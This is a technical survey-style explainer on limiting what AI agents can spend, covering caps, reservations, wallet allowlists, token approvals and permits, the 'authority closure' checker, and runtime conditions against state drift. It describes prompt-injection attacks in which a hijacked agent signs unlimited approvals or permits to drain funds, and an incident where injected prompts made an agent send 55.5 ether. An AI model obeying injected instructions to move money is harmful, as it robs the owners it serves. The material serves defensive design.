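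Overlapping policies can also make a cap looser than it looks. When two of Stripe's limits cover the same payment, the stricter one applies. In Wang's protocol, however, a payment only has to satisfy one of the agent's policies, so adding a stricter policy doesn't lower the cap unless the owner also removes the looser one.

When a parent agent hands work to helper agents, their budgets must come out of its own. Otherwise, a parent with $100 could give three helpers $100 each, and the group could spend $400. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a software library for agents, subtracts each helper's budget from the parent's. An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so giving a helper a budget of minus $50 would have added $50 to the parent's budget. The next version fixed this. Wang's protocol also subtracts a helper's limits from the parent's remaining budget.

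### When two requests see the same balance

A broker that checks every request against a cap can still let spending exceed the cap if it checks one request before recording the payment for another. Suppose the cap is $100, the agent has spent $40, and two requests for $50 arrive together. The broker reads a remaining balance of $60 for each request and approves both, which brings the total to $140. With twenty such requests, the total would be $1,040.

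The rule in *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for API access, could let overlapping payments exceed the daily budget. It adds the new amount to the day's spending and blocks the request if the total is over budget. But it counts only payments that have settled or whose payment tokens the agent has used, so it omits any payment that is approved but still in progress. Unless the program prevents overlapping requests in some other way, the rule can allow a second payment to draw on money already committed to the first.

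The remedy is to reserve the money before making the call and settle the account afterwards. Let *S* be the amount spent, *R* the amount reserved for requests in progress, and *e* the most that a new request could cost. The broker checks that

*S* + *R* + *e* ≤ *C*

and, if so, adds *e* to *R* in the same step, before it looks at any other request. When it learns the actual cost *a*, it subtracts *e* from *R* and adds *a* to *S*. In the example, the first request reserves $50, so the second would bring the total to $140 and the broker refuses it. The total can't exceed the cap as long as no request costs more than its reservation.

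Sometimes the broker can't tell whether a payment went through, such as when the connection fails. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, releases a reservation if the operation definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. Wang's protocol keeps the reservation once a signed transaction has left the signing program, because the agent could still submit that transaction later. If the broker relied on the agent to report failed payments, an attacker could have the agent report every payment as a failure and get the budget back each time.

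In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested the race with agents that divide work among helpers. A shared counter without a lock exceeded the cap in all 30 trials, while three other designs, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never exceeded it. Khan's own design uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice. This guards against a programmer forgetting the lock, but it didn't enforce the cap any better than a correctly locked counter.

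Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects. The most expensive overrun cost one user about $2,150. The reports show that an agent can run up a large bill without an attacker, for example by repeating a failed call. Khan found them by searching for such failures, so they don't show how common overruns are.

### Prices known only after the reply

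The amount of a bank transfer is fixed in advance, but a language model's provider charges for each token (a piece of a word) in both the request and the reply. The broker can't know the reply's length beforehand, so it has to reserve the highest possible price:

*e* = *p*₁ × *n* + *p*₂ × *m*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the request, *m* is the longest reply the request allows, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices per token for requests and replies. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million tokens for requests and $15 per million for replies. For a request of 20,000 tokens with a reply limit of 4,000, the broker reserves 12 cents, 6 for the request and 6 for the reply. If the reply has 500 tokens, the call costs 6.75 cents and the broker releases the other 5.25. The broker has to set or check the reply limit itself, because the agent writes the request.

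Estimates that are too high make the cap stricter than intended. Khan's default method estimates the token count from the length of the text and adds a safety margin, which reserves four to six times the actual cost. An agent with $10 left could run 100 ten-cent calls at once if the reservations were exact, but only 20 if the broker reserved 50 cents for each. An exact token count brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but in Khan's tests it added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

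Estimates that are too low are worse than those that are too high, because spending can then exceed the cap. According to Khan, providers of reasoning models charge for hidden intermediate text that the reply limit doesn't cover. For those models, he recommends relying first on the provider's own reasoning controls, with the broker's cap as a backup. If a provider's reply limit does include the hidden text, the estimate works normally.

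The broker also needs current prices. Concordat counts tokens and tool calls, and shortens the next reply to fit the remaining tokens, but it has no pricing data for models. The application has to report the dollar amounts, so a dollar cap is accurate only if those reports are.

With x402, a protocol that lets agents pay websites automatically, the seller sets the price. *Hardening x402* (2026) notes that an agent without a spending limit will pay whatever a server charges, and proposes caps per call and per day. In a version of x402 suited to metered services, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller later deducts the actual cost. The buyer's broker should reserve the whole maximum until the seller has finished. The seller faces the same race between requests. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes overdrafts, in which a seller does more work than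 the buyer's authorised maximum will pay for. This can happen when several requests are checked against one allowance without reserving any of it.

### Cap settings in blockchain wallets

ERC-8196 is an Ethereum specification for smart-contract wallets that agents operate under an owner's policy. Every policy must include a maximum value per transaction (`maxValuePerTx`) and a start and end time. A daily limit (`maxValuePerDay`) is optional. Without it, these fields allow any number of maximum-sized payments until the policy expires. The specification has no field for a total cap and doesn't define whether a day is a fixed or sliding window. The standard function for reading a policy returns the limit per transaction but not the daily limit, which is the more important cap, so an app that relies on this function can't show the daily limit to the owner.

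Both caps are in wei, the smallest unit of ether, Ethereum's currency. When a wallet sends a token such as USDC, whose value follows the dollar, the transaction's value field is normally zero, and the amount of USDC is in the data sent to the token's contract. If a wallet compares the caps only with the value field, an agent could send any amount of USDC without reaching either cap.

ERC-7710 is a standard for delegation. The wallet company Dynamic explains that the owner's smart-contract account signs a permission for a second account, such as an agent's, to carry out transactions on its behalf. The owner can attach limits to this permission, and MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists several that the company provides. A periodic limit has three main settings:

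- `periodAmount`, the most the agent may transfer in each period
- `periodDuration`, the length of the period in seconds
- `startDate`, when the first period begins

Periods run back to back from the start date, so the windows are fixed and the worst-case loss includes the extra window. Unused allowance expires when the period ends.

MetaMask also offers total caps and a streaming limit, which releases money steadily up to a maximum and lets unused allowance accumulate. In MetaMask's example, one token is available at the start and another 0.00001 becomes available each second, up to ten. If an agent spends nothing for ten and a half days, all ten tokens are available, and an attacker who then takes control can spend them at once. A daily cap with the same average rate would release less than one token a day.

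The payments company Circle checks each request from its agent wallets itself and keeps the count of spending. An owner who sets custom limits must set all four (per transaction, per day, per week and per month), and none may exceed the next. The day, week and month are sliding windows. Limits can cover all supported blockchains or just one, and if both are set, the stricter value applies. Without a custom limit, the cap is 100 USDC a month. To change a limit, the owner needs a code sent by email.

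Circle's limits also count blockchain approvals, which let another contract take tokens from the owner's wallet later. A thief could use an approval to get around a cap that counts only transfers, so Circle counts the full approved amount against the cap when the agent submits the approval. But if an approval predates the policy, a contract can still use it without passing Circle's checks.

The transfer limits cover only USDC and the euro token EURC, so they don't protect other tokens in the wallet. They also don't apply to wallets that a user imports from an existing key, according to the Circle command reference. Each user can have up to five agent wallets, according to the same reference. If all five have the default cap, an attacker who controls them could spend 500 USDC a month.

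### Currencies, fees and refunds

Owners usually think of a cap in their own currency, but an agent may pay in several. Wang's protocol sets a separate limit for each asset and never converts between them. This avoids depending on an exchange rate, but the agent can spend up to the limit in every asset, and the limits' value changes with the market. A limit of 0.05 ether a day is worth $100 when ether costs $2,000 and $200 when it costs $4,000.

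The alternative is to convert every payment into one currency, as Stripe does for its cards. This works well for dollars and euros, but an attacker might be able to push down the price the broker uses for a thinly traded token, so that a large payment counts as a small one.

Owners can also get the units wrong. Token contracts count in fractions of a token, and the size of the fraction varies by token. MetaMask's example writes one token as a 1 followed by 18 zeros, which is right for many tokens. USDC has only six decimal places, so an owner who copied that number into a USDC limit would allow a trillion dollars in spending.

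A spending check can miss costs that are added later or that it doesn't count. Stripe warns that later tips and fees can take a card over its limit, and that its spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. On a blockchain, the sender often pays a network fee on top of the amount transferred. If a cap on transfers doesn't include this fee, an attacker could waste the owner's money by setting it very high. A broker can prevent this by including the maximum fee in the amount it reserves.

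It is safer for a broker not to let refunds increase a periodic allowance. If the broker subtracts refunds from the current day's spending, an attacker could have the agent cancel an $800 flight that the owner booked last month, wait for the refund, and then spend $800 more than the daily cap normally allows. The drawback is that an agent exchanging a faulty purchase may have to wait until the next day or ask its owner before buying the replacement.

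### The attacker's allowance

A spending cap limits how much an attacker can steal but doesn't detect the theft. The broker can't distinguish a $90 payment to a supplier from a $90 payment to an attacker if both satisfy its other rules. The cap also has to cover the most the agent legitimately spends in a day. If an agent usually spends $20 a day but sometimes needs $100, a $100 cap lets an attacker spend five times the usual amount every day. Wang notes that even with correct reservations, an attacker can use up the remaining daily budget within seconds.

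Owners can narrow this gap by giving an agent a budget for each task instead of a standing allowance. An agent that needs $60 for a train ticket can receive permission to spend $60, expiring that evening. An attacker who takes control of the agent the next day cannot use that permission. This works less well for an agent whose spending is hard to predict, such as one that pays for cloud computing as demand changes.

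The maximum loss grows with the length of the compromise, so fast detection reduces the loss. Google Cloud sends alerts when spending reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of a budget, which could reveal an attacker who spends quickly. But a patient attacker can keep each day's spending close to normal and drain the account slowly.

An attacker can also use a cap to cause an outage. When spending on a service exceeds its Google Cloud cap, Google pauses that service across the whole project until the next month, unless the owner lifts the cap. An injected agent that shares a project with a company's website could use up the budget and take part of the website offline. Separate projects with their own caps would keep the website running, but the company's total exposure would be the sum of those caps.

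## Permitted contracts and what a signature allows

An agent that stays under its spending cap can still send money to a thief, so owners of blockchain accounts also limit which contracts the agent's key may call and who may receive the funds. A contract allowlist resembles a list of permitted hosts but is harder to get right, because some signatures move no money immediately but allow somebody else to move it later.

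### What a wallet signs

A blockchain account has a private signing key, and the network carries out any valid instruction signed with that key. On Ethereum and related blockchains such as Base, the usual instruction is a transaction, which contains a destination address, an amount of ether and some data. If the destination is a contract, the data specify which of its functions to run and with what arguments.

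Tokens such as USDC are contracts that record how much each address owns. To pay a shop 25 USDC, a wallet signs a transaction whose destination is the USDC contract and whose data calls the contract's `transfer` function with the shop's address and the amount.

Token contracts also have an `approve` function, which gives another address, the spender, an allowance. The call itself moves no money, but the spender can then call `transferFrom` to move tokens out of the owner's account, up to the allowance and to any address. Exchanges need approvals to collect the tokens a user wants to trade. An ordinary approval has no expiry date, and its amount can be unlimited.

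A wallet can also sign messages that are not transactions. *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020) defines the permit, a message that creates the same allowance as `approve`. The owner signs it off the blockchain and gives it to someone else, who submits it and pays the network fee. Another standard, ERC-3009, lets the owner authorize a single payment in the same way, by signing the recipient, the amount, a start and end time, and a number that works only once. The x402 payments described earlier usually take this form.

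### Signing services

Giving an agent a signing key is riskier than giving it an API key. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, Algithami (2026) describes a signing key as a bearer asset that gives its holder direct control of the account, and notes that nobody can reverse a finalised transaction. An owner who discovers a theft can't ask an issuer to cancel the key or return the money.

A signing service keeps the key away from the agent, as in broker execution. The agent sends the service an unsigned transaction or message. The service decodes the request, compares it with the policy for that key, and returns either a signature or a refusal. For an ordinary account, the network checks only that the signature is valid, so the service has to check the policy before signing.

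Keeping an agent's key secret doesn't prevent theft if an attacker can get the agent to sign transfers. *Agentic security*, published by Turnkey, which sells a signing service, describes a theft from the crypto agent AIXBT in March 2025. An attacker got into the agent's dashboard and queued two prompts telling it to send 55.5 ether, then worth about $105,000. The agent made both transfers. A list of permitted recipients would have blocked them, provided the attacker couldn't edit the list from the same dashboard.

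The policy service can hold part of the key instead of all of it. Algithami describes threshold signing, which splits a key into shares so that a minimum number of parties must cooperate to produce a signature. The policy service can be one of those parties and refuse to sign when a transaction breaks the rules. But if any two of three shares are enough, the agent and one other party can sign without it. The policy service has a veto only if every signature requires its share, and then an outage at the service stops all payments.

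### From contract address to recipient

The rules for a transaction can be coarse or fine. The table shows what an injected agent can still do with a USDC account as the owner makes the rules stricter.

| What the rule checks | What it permits | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Any call to the USDC contract | Pay anyone or approve any spender |
| Function | Only `transfer` | Pay anyone any amount |
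| Amount | `transfer` of up to 25 USDC | Pay anyone, many times |
| Recipient | `transfer` of up to 25 USDC to one shop | Pay that shop, many times |

A cap on total spending, as described in the previous section, limits the repeated payments.

Developers can easily stop at the coarsest rule, which allows a whole contract. Privy's *Ethereum examples*, the documentation of another signing service, includes a sample allowlist policy that, for transactions, checks only that the destination is the USDC contract on Base. It therefore permits every function of that contract, including `approve`. Another sample limits USDC transfers with a number meant for ether, the unit mistake described under spending caps, and so permits transfers of up to ten billion dollars each. These samples are mainly there to demonstrate the syntax, but developers tend to copy samples.

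Checking arguments requires knowing how the contract encodes them. Turnkey's *Ethereum (EVM)* recommends uploading the contract's interface so that a rule can refer to an argument by name. Without the interface, a rule has to compare bytes at fixed positions in the data and can silently stop working if the encoding changes.

Some wallets have a function that batches several calls into one transaction, so a rule that checks only the outer transaction misses the calls inside it. Turnkey's rules can examine every call in a batch. One of its sample rules requires each call to go to a permitted contract and send no ether, but it doesn't check which function each call runs. If the permitted contract is USDC, the batch can include an unlimited approval.

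A small difference in wording can also undo a limit. Turnkey has a sample rule meant to allow token permissions only below 100 USDC. The message it checks can list several permissions, and the rule allows the message if *any* of them is for less than 100 USDC. An attacker could therefore include one permission for 1 USDC and a second for the whole balance. To prevent this, the rule would have to require that *all* the permissions meet the limit.

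### Rules that forbid

Rules that forbid particular requests can fail unnoticed, as they can for web requests. Turnkey skips any rule whose condition causes an error, for example by referring to a field that the request doesn't have. A skipped allow rule grants nothing, but when a deny rule is skipped, another rule can let the request through.

Privy has a similar problem with signed messages. Privy's *Sanctions screening for x402 payments* explains that a condition on a message's contents works only if the rule lists the message's fields exactly as the client sends them, in the same order. Otherwise, a rule that denies payments to a sanctioned address never takes effect. Privy's remedy is to tie the rule that allows payments to the same list of fields. Then, if the format changes, neither rule matches and Privy refuses the payment, because it denies anything that no rule permits.

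A blocklist also can't cover contracts that don't exist yet, so it can't replace an allowlist. An attacker can deploy a new contract at a new address within minutes. ERC-8196, the draft standard for agents' wallets discussed under spending caps, requires both lists. Its policy has no field for a function's arguments, so by itself it can't limit USDC payments to one recipient.

### How an approval defeats a recipient rule

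Suppose an owner wants an agent to pay only one supplier. The policy permits `transfer` on the USDC contract only if the recipient is the supplier. The agent also uses an exchange, so the owner permits `approve` on the same contract and leaves its arguments open. An attacker can then take the whole balance in two steps:

1. The injected agent asks for a signature on `approve`, with the attacker as spender and an unlimited amount. The request matches the policy, so the service signs it.
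2. The attacker calls `transferFrom` from their own account and sends the owner's USDC to themselves.

The recipient rule never applies to the second step, because the attacker signs that transaction with their own key and the owner's signing service isn't involved. The rule still works for `transfer`, so testing it with a forbidden transfer wouldn't reveal the problem. To prevent this, the owner has to forbid calls to `approve` or restrict the spender and the amount in them.

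ERC-7710 delegations, which let the owner of a smart-contract account give an agent limited powers, have the same problem. Ethereum's *ERC-7710* specifies only the function for using a delegation. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* points out that the limits, called caveats, come from MetaMask's own framework. An owner therefore can't assume that every wallet supporting the standard enforces them.

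MetaMask provides `allowedTargets` to list permitted contracts, `allowedMethods` to list functions, and `allowedCalldata` to fix part of the data in a call. An owner could use `allowedCalldata` to require a function's first argument to be the supplier's address. For `transfer`, the first argument is the recipient. For `approve`, it is the spender, who can send the tokens anywhere. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the recipient as fixed only if `transfer` is the only function the delegation permits. MetaMask advises using `allowedCalldata` only for arguments of fixed length, such as addresses and numbers, because checking text or lists this way is error-prone.

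### Messages that bypass transaction rules

Rules for transactions don't apply to signed messages. An agent paying through x402 on Base signs an ERC-3009 message, and a separate service, the facilitator, submits it. Privy warns that screening only transactions misses these payments. Its sample contract allowlist also has a rule that lets the wallet sign any structured message for Base. A permit is such a message, so a prompt-injected agent could approve an attacker as spender without requesting a transaction.

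Turnkey's sample rule for USDC permits checks only the token's name and the type of message, not the spender, amount or deadline. Its sample for ERC-3009 payments has the same gap, so the agent could choose any recipient.

Some services also sign raw data, such as a hash that the agent has computed. The service can't apply rules about recipients or amounts to a hash, because it can't recover the original message. This is especially dangerous with EIP-7702, which lets an ordinary account install contract code by signing an authorisation. Turnkey warns that anyone holding such an authorisation can submit it. If the installed code doesn't check who is calling it, anyone can then empty the account. According to Turnkey, no policy can stop a key that signs raw hashes from signing one of these authorisations, so an owner who needs raw signing should use a separate key for it.

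### Authority closure

The examples so far show that comparing a request's visible fields with a list isn't always enough. You and colleagues offer a stricter test, based on everything that someone could do with the signed object. They first write down what the buyer has approved, called the mandate:

*M* = (*c*, *a*, *Y*, *κ*, [*t*₀, *t*₁])

Here *c* is the blockchain, *a* the token, *Y* the set of permitted payees, *κ* the most the agent may pay in total, and [*t*₀, *t*₁] the time window. A sequence of transfers out of the buyer's account complies with the mandate if every transfer is on chain *c*, in token *a*, to an address in *Y* and within the window, and the amounts total at most *κ*.

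The authority closure of a signed object *σ*, written Auth(*σ*), is every sequence of transfers that someone holding the object could cause with it. The holder may wait, split the amount, submit the object twice or choose any argument the contract leaves open. The attacker may control the agent, the merchant, the facilitator and the spender, but can't use any of the buyer's other signatures. The object respects the mandate if

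Auth(*σ*) ⊆ Allowed(*M*)

where Allowed(*M*) is the set of complying sequences. One possible sequence outside that set is enough to fail the test, even if the merchant has no intention of causing it.

### A permit for 25 USDC

You et al. illustrate the test with a buyer who asks an agent to buy a coffee subscription for at most 25 USDC on Base, by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit. Every field matches the buyer's instructions, but two of them limit something other than what the buyer intended.

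| Field in the permit | The buyer's instruction | What the field actually limits |
|---|---|---|
| Spender: the shop's address | Pay this shop | Who can take the tokens, not who receives them |
| Amount: 25 USDC | Pay at most 25 | The total the spender can take |
| Deadline: Friday | Pay by Friday | When someone can submit the permit, not when the spender can use the allowance |
| Contract: USDC on Base | Pay in USDC on Base | The token and the blockchain |

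Suppose someone submits the permit on Wednesday. The USDC contract records an allowance of 25 for the shop, and that allowance remains after Friday. A month later, a thief steals the shop's key and uses it to send the buyer's 25 USDC to their own address. The payee and the date both violate the mandate. Simulating the permit beforehand wouldn't have revealed this, because submitting a permit doesn't change anyone's balance.

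The researchers carried out a similar attack on a local test chain. The permit was for 285.09 USDC, and the mandate expired 46.4 hours after signing. The attacker's program moved the full amount to its own address 30 days after the mandate expired.

A buyer who signs a permit for exactly 25 USDC can't lose more than that through the permit. An unlimited permit would expose the account's entire USDC balance, including money that arrives later. Ethereum's *ERC-8255* proposes token approvals that expire, but the permit's deadline would still limit only when someone can submit the permit.

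### Which signatures can respect a mandate

You et al. prove that a signed object can comply with a mandate with fixed payees, a cap and an expiry date only if it fixes who receives the money, limits the total and restricts when the transfer itself can happen. Some common objects cannot meet these conditions, whatever values the agent puts in their fields.

| Signed object | Fixes the recipient | Limits the time of transfer | Can respect the mandate |
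|---|---|---|---|
| Token approval | No | No | No |
| ERC-2612 permit | No | No | No |
| Permit2 allowance | No | Yes | No |
| Permit2 signature transfer, no recipient bound | No | Yes | No |
| Signed transfer that the agent holds | Yes | No | No |
| ERC-3009 payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x402 payment through Permit2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ERC-7710 delegation | With the right caveats | With the right caveats | Yes |

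Permit2 is a shared contract from Uniswap, the company behind a large token exchange. A user approves Permit2 once, and it then moves tokens when it receives further signatures from the user. Uniswap's *Permit2 Overview* describes two forms: an allowance that lasts for a set time and a one-time signature transfer. According to Uniswap's *Signature transfer*, the spender in a basic signature transfer supplies the recipient's address when making the call, so the user's signature doesn't fix that address.

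x402 solves this by adding the recipient to the signed message and naming a settlement contract as the only spender. That contract's code pays the address in the message. The protection depends on the code, because a lookalike contract could accept the same kind of message and ignore the address. The wallet therefore has to know which settlement contracts to trust.

An ordinary signed transfer fixes the recipient and the amount but has no expiry date. If the agent keeps it instead of sending it, someone can submit it months later. You et al. accept ordinary transfers when the wallet sends them itself, assuming that the transfers execute immediately. But the network can delay a transaction, so they advise wallets to refuse such transfers when the mandate has a deadline.

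A "yes" in the table means only that the object can comply with the mandate if its fields are set correctly. If they are not, an ERC-3009 payment may become valid before the approved start date, or a daily allowance can add up to more than a cap on the whole purchase.

An owner who trusts the payee can use a more lenient version of the test that lets the payee take its money and send it anywhere. Permit2 allowances and signature transfers can then comply if the spender is a permitted payee. Ordinary approvals and permits still can't, because their allowances don't expire.

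### Testing the checks

Closure, a checker written by You et al. in about 230 lines of Python, applies this test before a wallet signs. It uses the rules of the contract that will use the signed object to work out the object's chain, token, possible recipients, largest total and time window. It accepts the object only if all five fit the mandate. If the object involves code that Closure doesn't recognise, Closure assumes the worst and normally refuses.

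To compare Closure with simpler checks, the researchers generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 kinds, some correct and others faulty. They ran 62,979 short programs on a local test chain to see what an attacker could do with each object. The programs used the published code of Permit2, x402's settlement contracts and MetaMask's delegation framework, with small changes, and a substitute for USDC. At least one program caused a forbidden transfer with 1,680 of the objects, and none did with the other 450.

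| Check before signing | Violating objects accepted, of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulating the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulation plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 |
| Address allowlist with basic limits | 646 |
| Matching the displayed fields | 570 |
| Matching the displayed fields and expiry | 295 |
| The same, only for kinds of object that can comply | 175 |
| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 objects that had no violation, while the address allowlist wrongly refused 108 of them. Closure's median decision time was at most 12 microseconds for any kind of object.

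Even together, the field-and-expiry check and the address allowlist passed 265 violating objects. Of these, 90 were permits, Permit2 allowances or Permit2 signature transfers that, like the coffee example, had correct fields but let the spender choose the recipient. In another 30 cases, the agent had signed the same payment twice, as it might after a failed attempt, and the merchant could collect both.

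The remaining 145 were subtler. In 90, the authority began before the approved start date. The other 55 were near misses, which exceeded a limit by as little as one second or a millionth of a dollar. A buyer would hardly notice many of the near misses, so the 120 open-recipient and duplicate cases are better evidence of a practical problem than the full 265. These figures don't measure how often agents sign such objects, because the researchers chose the faults and how many examples of each to generate.

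The test also covered the check that x402's facilitators make, which compares a payment with the merchant's stated requirements. This check applied to 780 violating objects. It accepted 120 of them when the requirements were honest, and 690 when the merchant wrote the requirements to match the faulty payment. A facilitator can confirm that a payment meets the merchant's requirements, but not that the buyer agreed to them.

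Closure's perfect score calls for some caution because the same people wrote the checker and the attacks. They therefore also used a fuzzer, which generated its own sequences of actions. It found violations in 49 of the 56 violating objects in its sample and in none of the objects Closure had accepted. They also weakened Closure's rules in 22 ways, and the test objects exposed every change except one that had no effect. Both results suggest the test could have revealed an error in the rules, but nobody has yet reported running Closure on real customers' payments.

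### What the checker trusts

Closure assumes that the mandate is correct. People approve a purchase from a named shop in dollars, while the checker needs a blockchain address, a token contract and an amount in the token's smallest units. Someone has to maintain a trusted list that translates one into the other. If the agent supplies the shop's address instead, an attacker can get the agent to supply the attacker's address, and Closure will approve the payment.

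The checker also relies on a register of contracts whose code its authors have examined. An outdated register normally causes unnecessary refusals, not unsafe approvals. When the researchers removed the settlement contracts from it, Closure refused 150 valid payments. But a trusted contract could still have a bug, or the owner of an upgradeable contract such as USDC could change its code.

The proof covers the signed object by itself, or two ERC-3009 payments that the checker examines together. It assumes that the account has no other outstanding permissions except approvals for Permit2 and trusted delegation code. An old unlimited approval to a compromised exchange would remain dangerous even if the wallet checked every new request carefully.

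### Payments on Base

The same researchers studied real payments in *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). They sampled 26,653 USDC authorisations on Base between May and November 2026. Nearly all of those whose details they could decode came from x402. In 98.7% of cases, anyone who obtained the signature could have submitted it.

The risk is limited because the sampled authorisations were all for ERC-3009 payments, which fix the recipient and the amount, so a thief couldn't redirect the money. A thief could still submit a payment before the intended facilitator did, causing an apparent failure, or delay it until it expired. The median payment was about half a cent, and half of the payments had less than five minutes left when submitted. Because the sample contains only this kind of authorisation, it doesn't show how often agents sign approvals or permits.

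The researchers also attacked 12 kinds of authorisation on copies of deployed contracts, using 300 random mandates for each kind. They could redirect the money from every token approval, permit and plain Permit2 transfer, but not from any ERC-3009 payment.

Asking a person to check the wallet's screen may not solve the problem. Some safer designs send an ERC-3009 payment through an intermediate contract, which verifies the order and forwards the money to the merchant. In You and colleagues' test of MetaMask, the screen showed the intermediate contract as the recipient of such a payment and didn't name the merchant. When they changed the order, only a long code on the screen changed, and a buyer couldn't interpret it.

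### Writing the policy

For an agent that only makes payments, the safest policy refuses all approvals and permits, and allows ERC-3009 messages whose chain, token contract, recipient, amount and time window all match the owner's rules. The signing service should also reserve money for each signed payment, as a broker does for other spending, so that retries can't exceed the cap.

x402 payments through Permit2 do need an initial approval, but the spender is Permit2 itself, which can't move the tokens without a further signature. The owner can grant this approval once, outside the agent's session, and let the service check each later signature. An agent can also help to clean up old approvals. MetaMask has a caveat that lets an agent revoke approvals and do nothing else, so an attacker who controlled the agent could interrupt a service but couldn't take money.

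A trading agent is harder to restrict because it has to grant token approvals and send tokens to an exchange instead of a fixed payee. The owner can limit the approved spender to the exchange's contract, the approved amount to the size of the trade, and the recipient of the purchased tokens to the owner's wallet. But how much the owner gets back depends on the exchange's code and prices when the trade executes, and an attacker may be able to influence these after the check. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports that, in tests that included such changes, a fixed allowlist prevented 71.4% of harmful scenarios and simulation alone prevented 57.9%.

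## Checking what a transaction does when it executes

Most of the failures in those tests happened because a check before signing reflects the blockchain's state at that moment, but the transaction runs later, when other transactions may have changed the contracts it uses. *Proof-Gated Signing*, by Bravish Ghosh, calls this change state drift. State drift explains all 40 harmful scenarios that the allowlist missed and 50 of the 59 that simulation missed. Attackers can cause it on purpose because transactions usually wait in a public queue, where anyone can read them, before they run.

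### A contract that changes after the check

The code at an Ethereum address is normally permanent, so developers who want to be able to fix bugs later split a contract in two. One part, the proxy, holds the money, the records, and the address of a second contract that contains the code. Every call to the proxy runs that code on the proxy's data. An administrator upgrades the contract by replacing the stored address, and users keep calling the same proxy.

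In *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found 830,387 upgradeable contracts on two large blockchains, about 10% of which had ever been upgraded. They also collected 14 incidents in which an upgrade introduced malicious code, with losses of $115 million. Users can easily miss an upgrade, because the main public websites for inspecting these blockchains failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts.

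Suppose an agent wants to exchange 10,000 USDC for ether at an upgradeable trading pool whose administrator is an attacker. A simulation runs the pool's current, harmless code and shows that the wallet will receive 3.96 ether. The guard approves the trade and signs it. Before the trade executes, the attacker points the pool's proxy to new code that takes the USDC and pays nothing. The signed transaction is still valid because its address, function and amount are unchanged. A contract allowlist would also allow it if the owner had listed the pool.

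A transaction's outcome can drift from what was expected even without a contract upgrade. In a sandwich attack, a trader sees a pending purchase, buys the same token first to push up the price, and sells it after the victim has bought at the higher price. The owner of a token that charges a fee on transfers can also raise the fee just before the transaction executes.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft of this kind from a human user. A phishing site offered a small payout, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny amount of ether coming in. The site then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later, the victim signed and lost 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895.

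A fresh simulation at the moment of signing would probably have exposed that theft. In *TxT*, Ivanov, Yan and Kompalli (2023) built a tool that keeps checking whether a preview is still valid until the user submits the transaction. It could verify 96.5% of 1.3 billion past transactions, but they left attacks that reorder pending transactions for future work. Repeating the simulation can't reveal a change that happens after the wallet signs. In *WalletProbe*, Hu, He and Wang (2025) found that all ten wallet extensions with simulators that they tested were exposed to such changes, which they call an inherent limitation of simulators.

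### From a simulation to enforced conditions

Ghosh's method keeps the simulation but adds conditions that the wallet checks while the transaction runs. The money is in a smart-contract wallet, and a separate program, the guard, holds the signing key. The agent can only propose a batch of calls, which the guard handles in five steps:

1. **Simulate.** The guard runs the batch on a local copy of the blockchain, then restores the copy.
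2. **Extract the effects.** It lists the change in each tracked asset, any allowances left behind, the owners of contracts that belong to the wallet, and payments to other accounts. It refuses the batch if money goes to an ordinary account that isn't a permitted payee, if an untrusted spender keeps an allowance, if a contract changes owner, or if a token without a known price moves in or out.
3. **Prove the value policy.** It checks that the loss is acceptable at every price within a set range.
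4. **Write the conditions.** It turns the simulated result into minimum acceptable results, and proves that any outcome meeting them also satisfies the policy.
5. **Execute.** The wallet records its balances, runs the batch and checks the conditions. If any condition fails, the wallet reverts the whole batch.

The batch is atomic, so either all of it takes effect or none of it does. A revert cancels every change the batch made, including changes in other contracts, so the owner loses only the network fee.

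### The loss and budget rules

Let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance of asset *a*, which is negative if the balance falls. Let *p*ₐ be the asset's price and πₐ the amount the guard credits as a payment to permitted payees. The unexplained loss *L* and the value leaving the wallet *V*, which excludes those payments, are

*L* = −Σ Δₐ*p*ₐ − Σ πₐ*p*ₐ

*V* = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ) *p*ₐ

with each sum running over all tracked assets. The value policy has two rules:

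*L* ≤ *sV* + *f*

*D* + *L* ≤ *B*

Here *s* is the share of the outgoing value that a batch may lose, *f* is a small fixed allowance, *D* is the loss already recorded in the session, and *B* is the session's budget. In the tests, *s* was 3%, *f* was $25 and *B* was $5,000. Prices could vary by 0.5% in either direction.

In the pool example, suppose USDC is worth $1 and ether $2,500. The wallet gives up tokens worth $10,000 and receives tokens worth $9,900, so *L* is $100, below the limit of $325. The least favourable prices in the range are $1.005 for USDC and $2,487.50 for ether. At those prices the loss is $199.50 and the limit is $326.50, so the trade still passes.

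The guard then writes the conditions that the wallet pays out at most 10,000 USDC and receives at least 3.9204 ether, which is 99% of the simulated amount. If it receives exactly that much at the least favourable prices, the loss is about $298, which is within the limit. If that loss had been too large, the guard would have tried again without the 1% tolerance, and refused to sign if that failed too. When the attacker replaces the pool's code, the wallet receives no ether, so the second condition fails and the USDC returns to the wallet.

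Payments to permitted payees don't count as losses. If the wallet pays a 500 USDC invoice, Δ is −500 and π is 500, so *L* is zero. A separate cap limits what each payee may receive.

For the proofs, the guard uses a solver, a program that searches for a combination of prices and outcomes that would break the rules. If none exists, the rules hold for the whole range. If the solver finds one, the guard can give it to the agent or the owner as the reason for refusing. Ghosh acknowledges that for rules this simple, a program could check only the extreme values. A solver becomes useful when an owner adds rules that link several assets.

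### Why drift can't break the rules

The paper's theorem applies to any batch that the wallet completes without reverting. If the solver has proved that the rules hold for all prices in the range and all outcomes that meet the conditions, the actual outcome satisfies the rules, whatever happened on the blockchain between the check and the execution.
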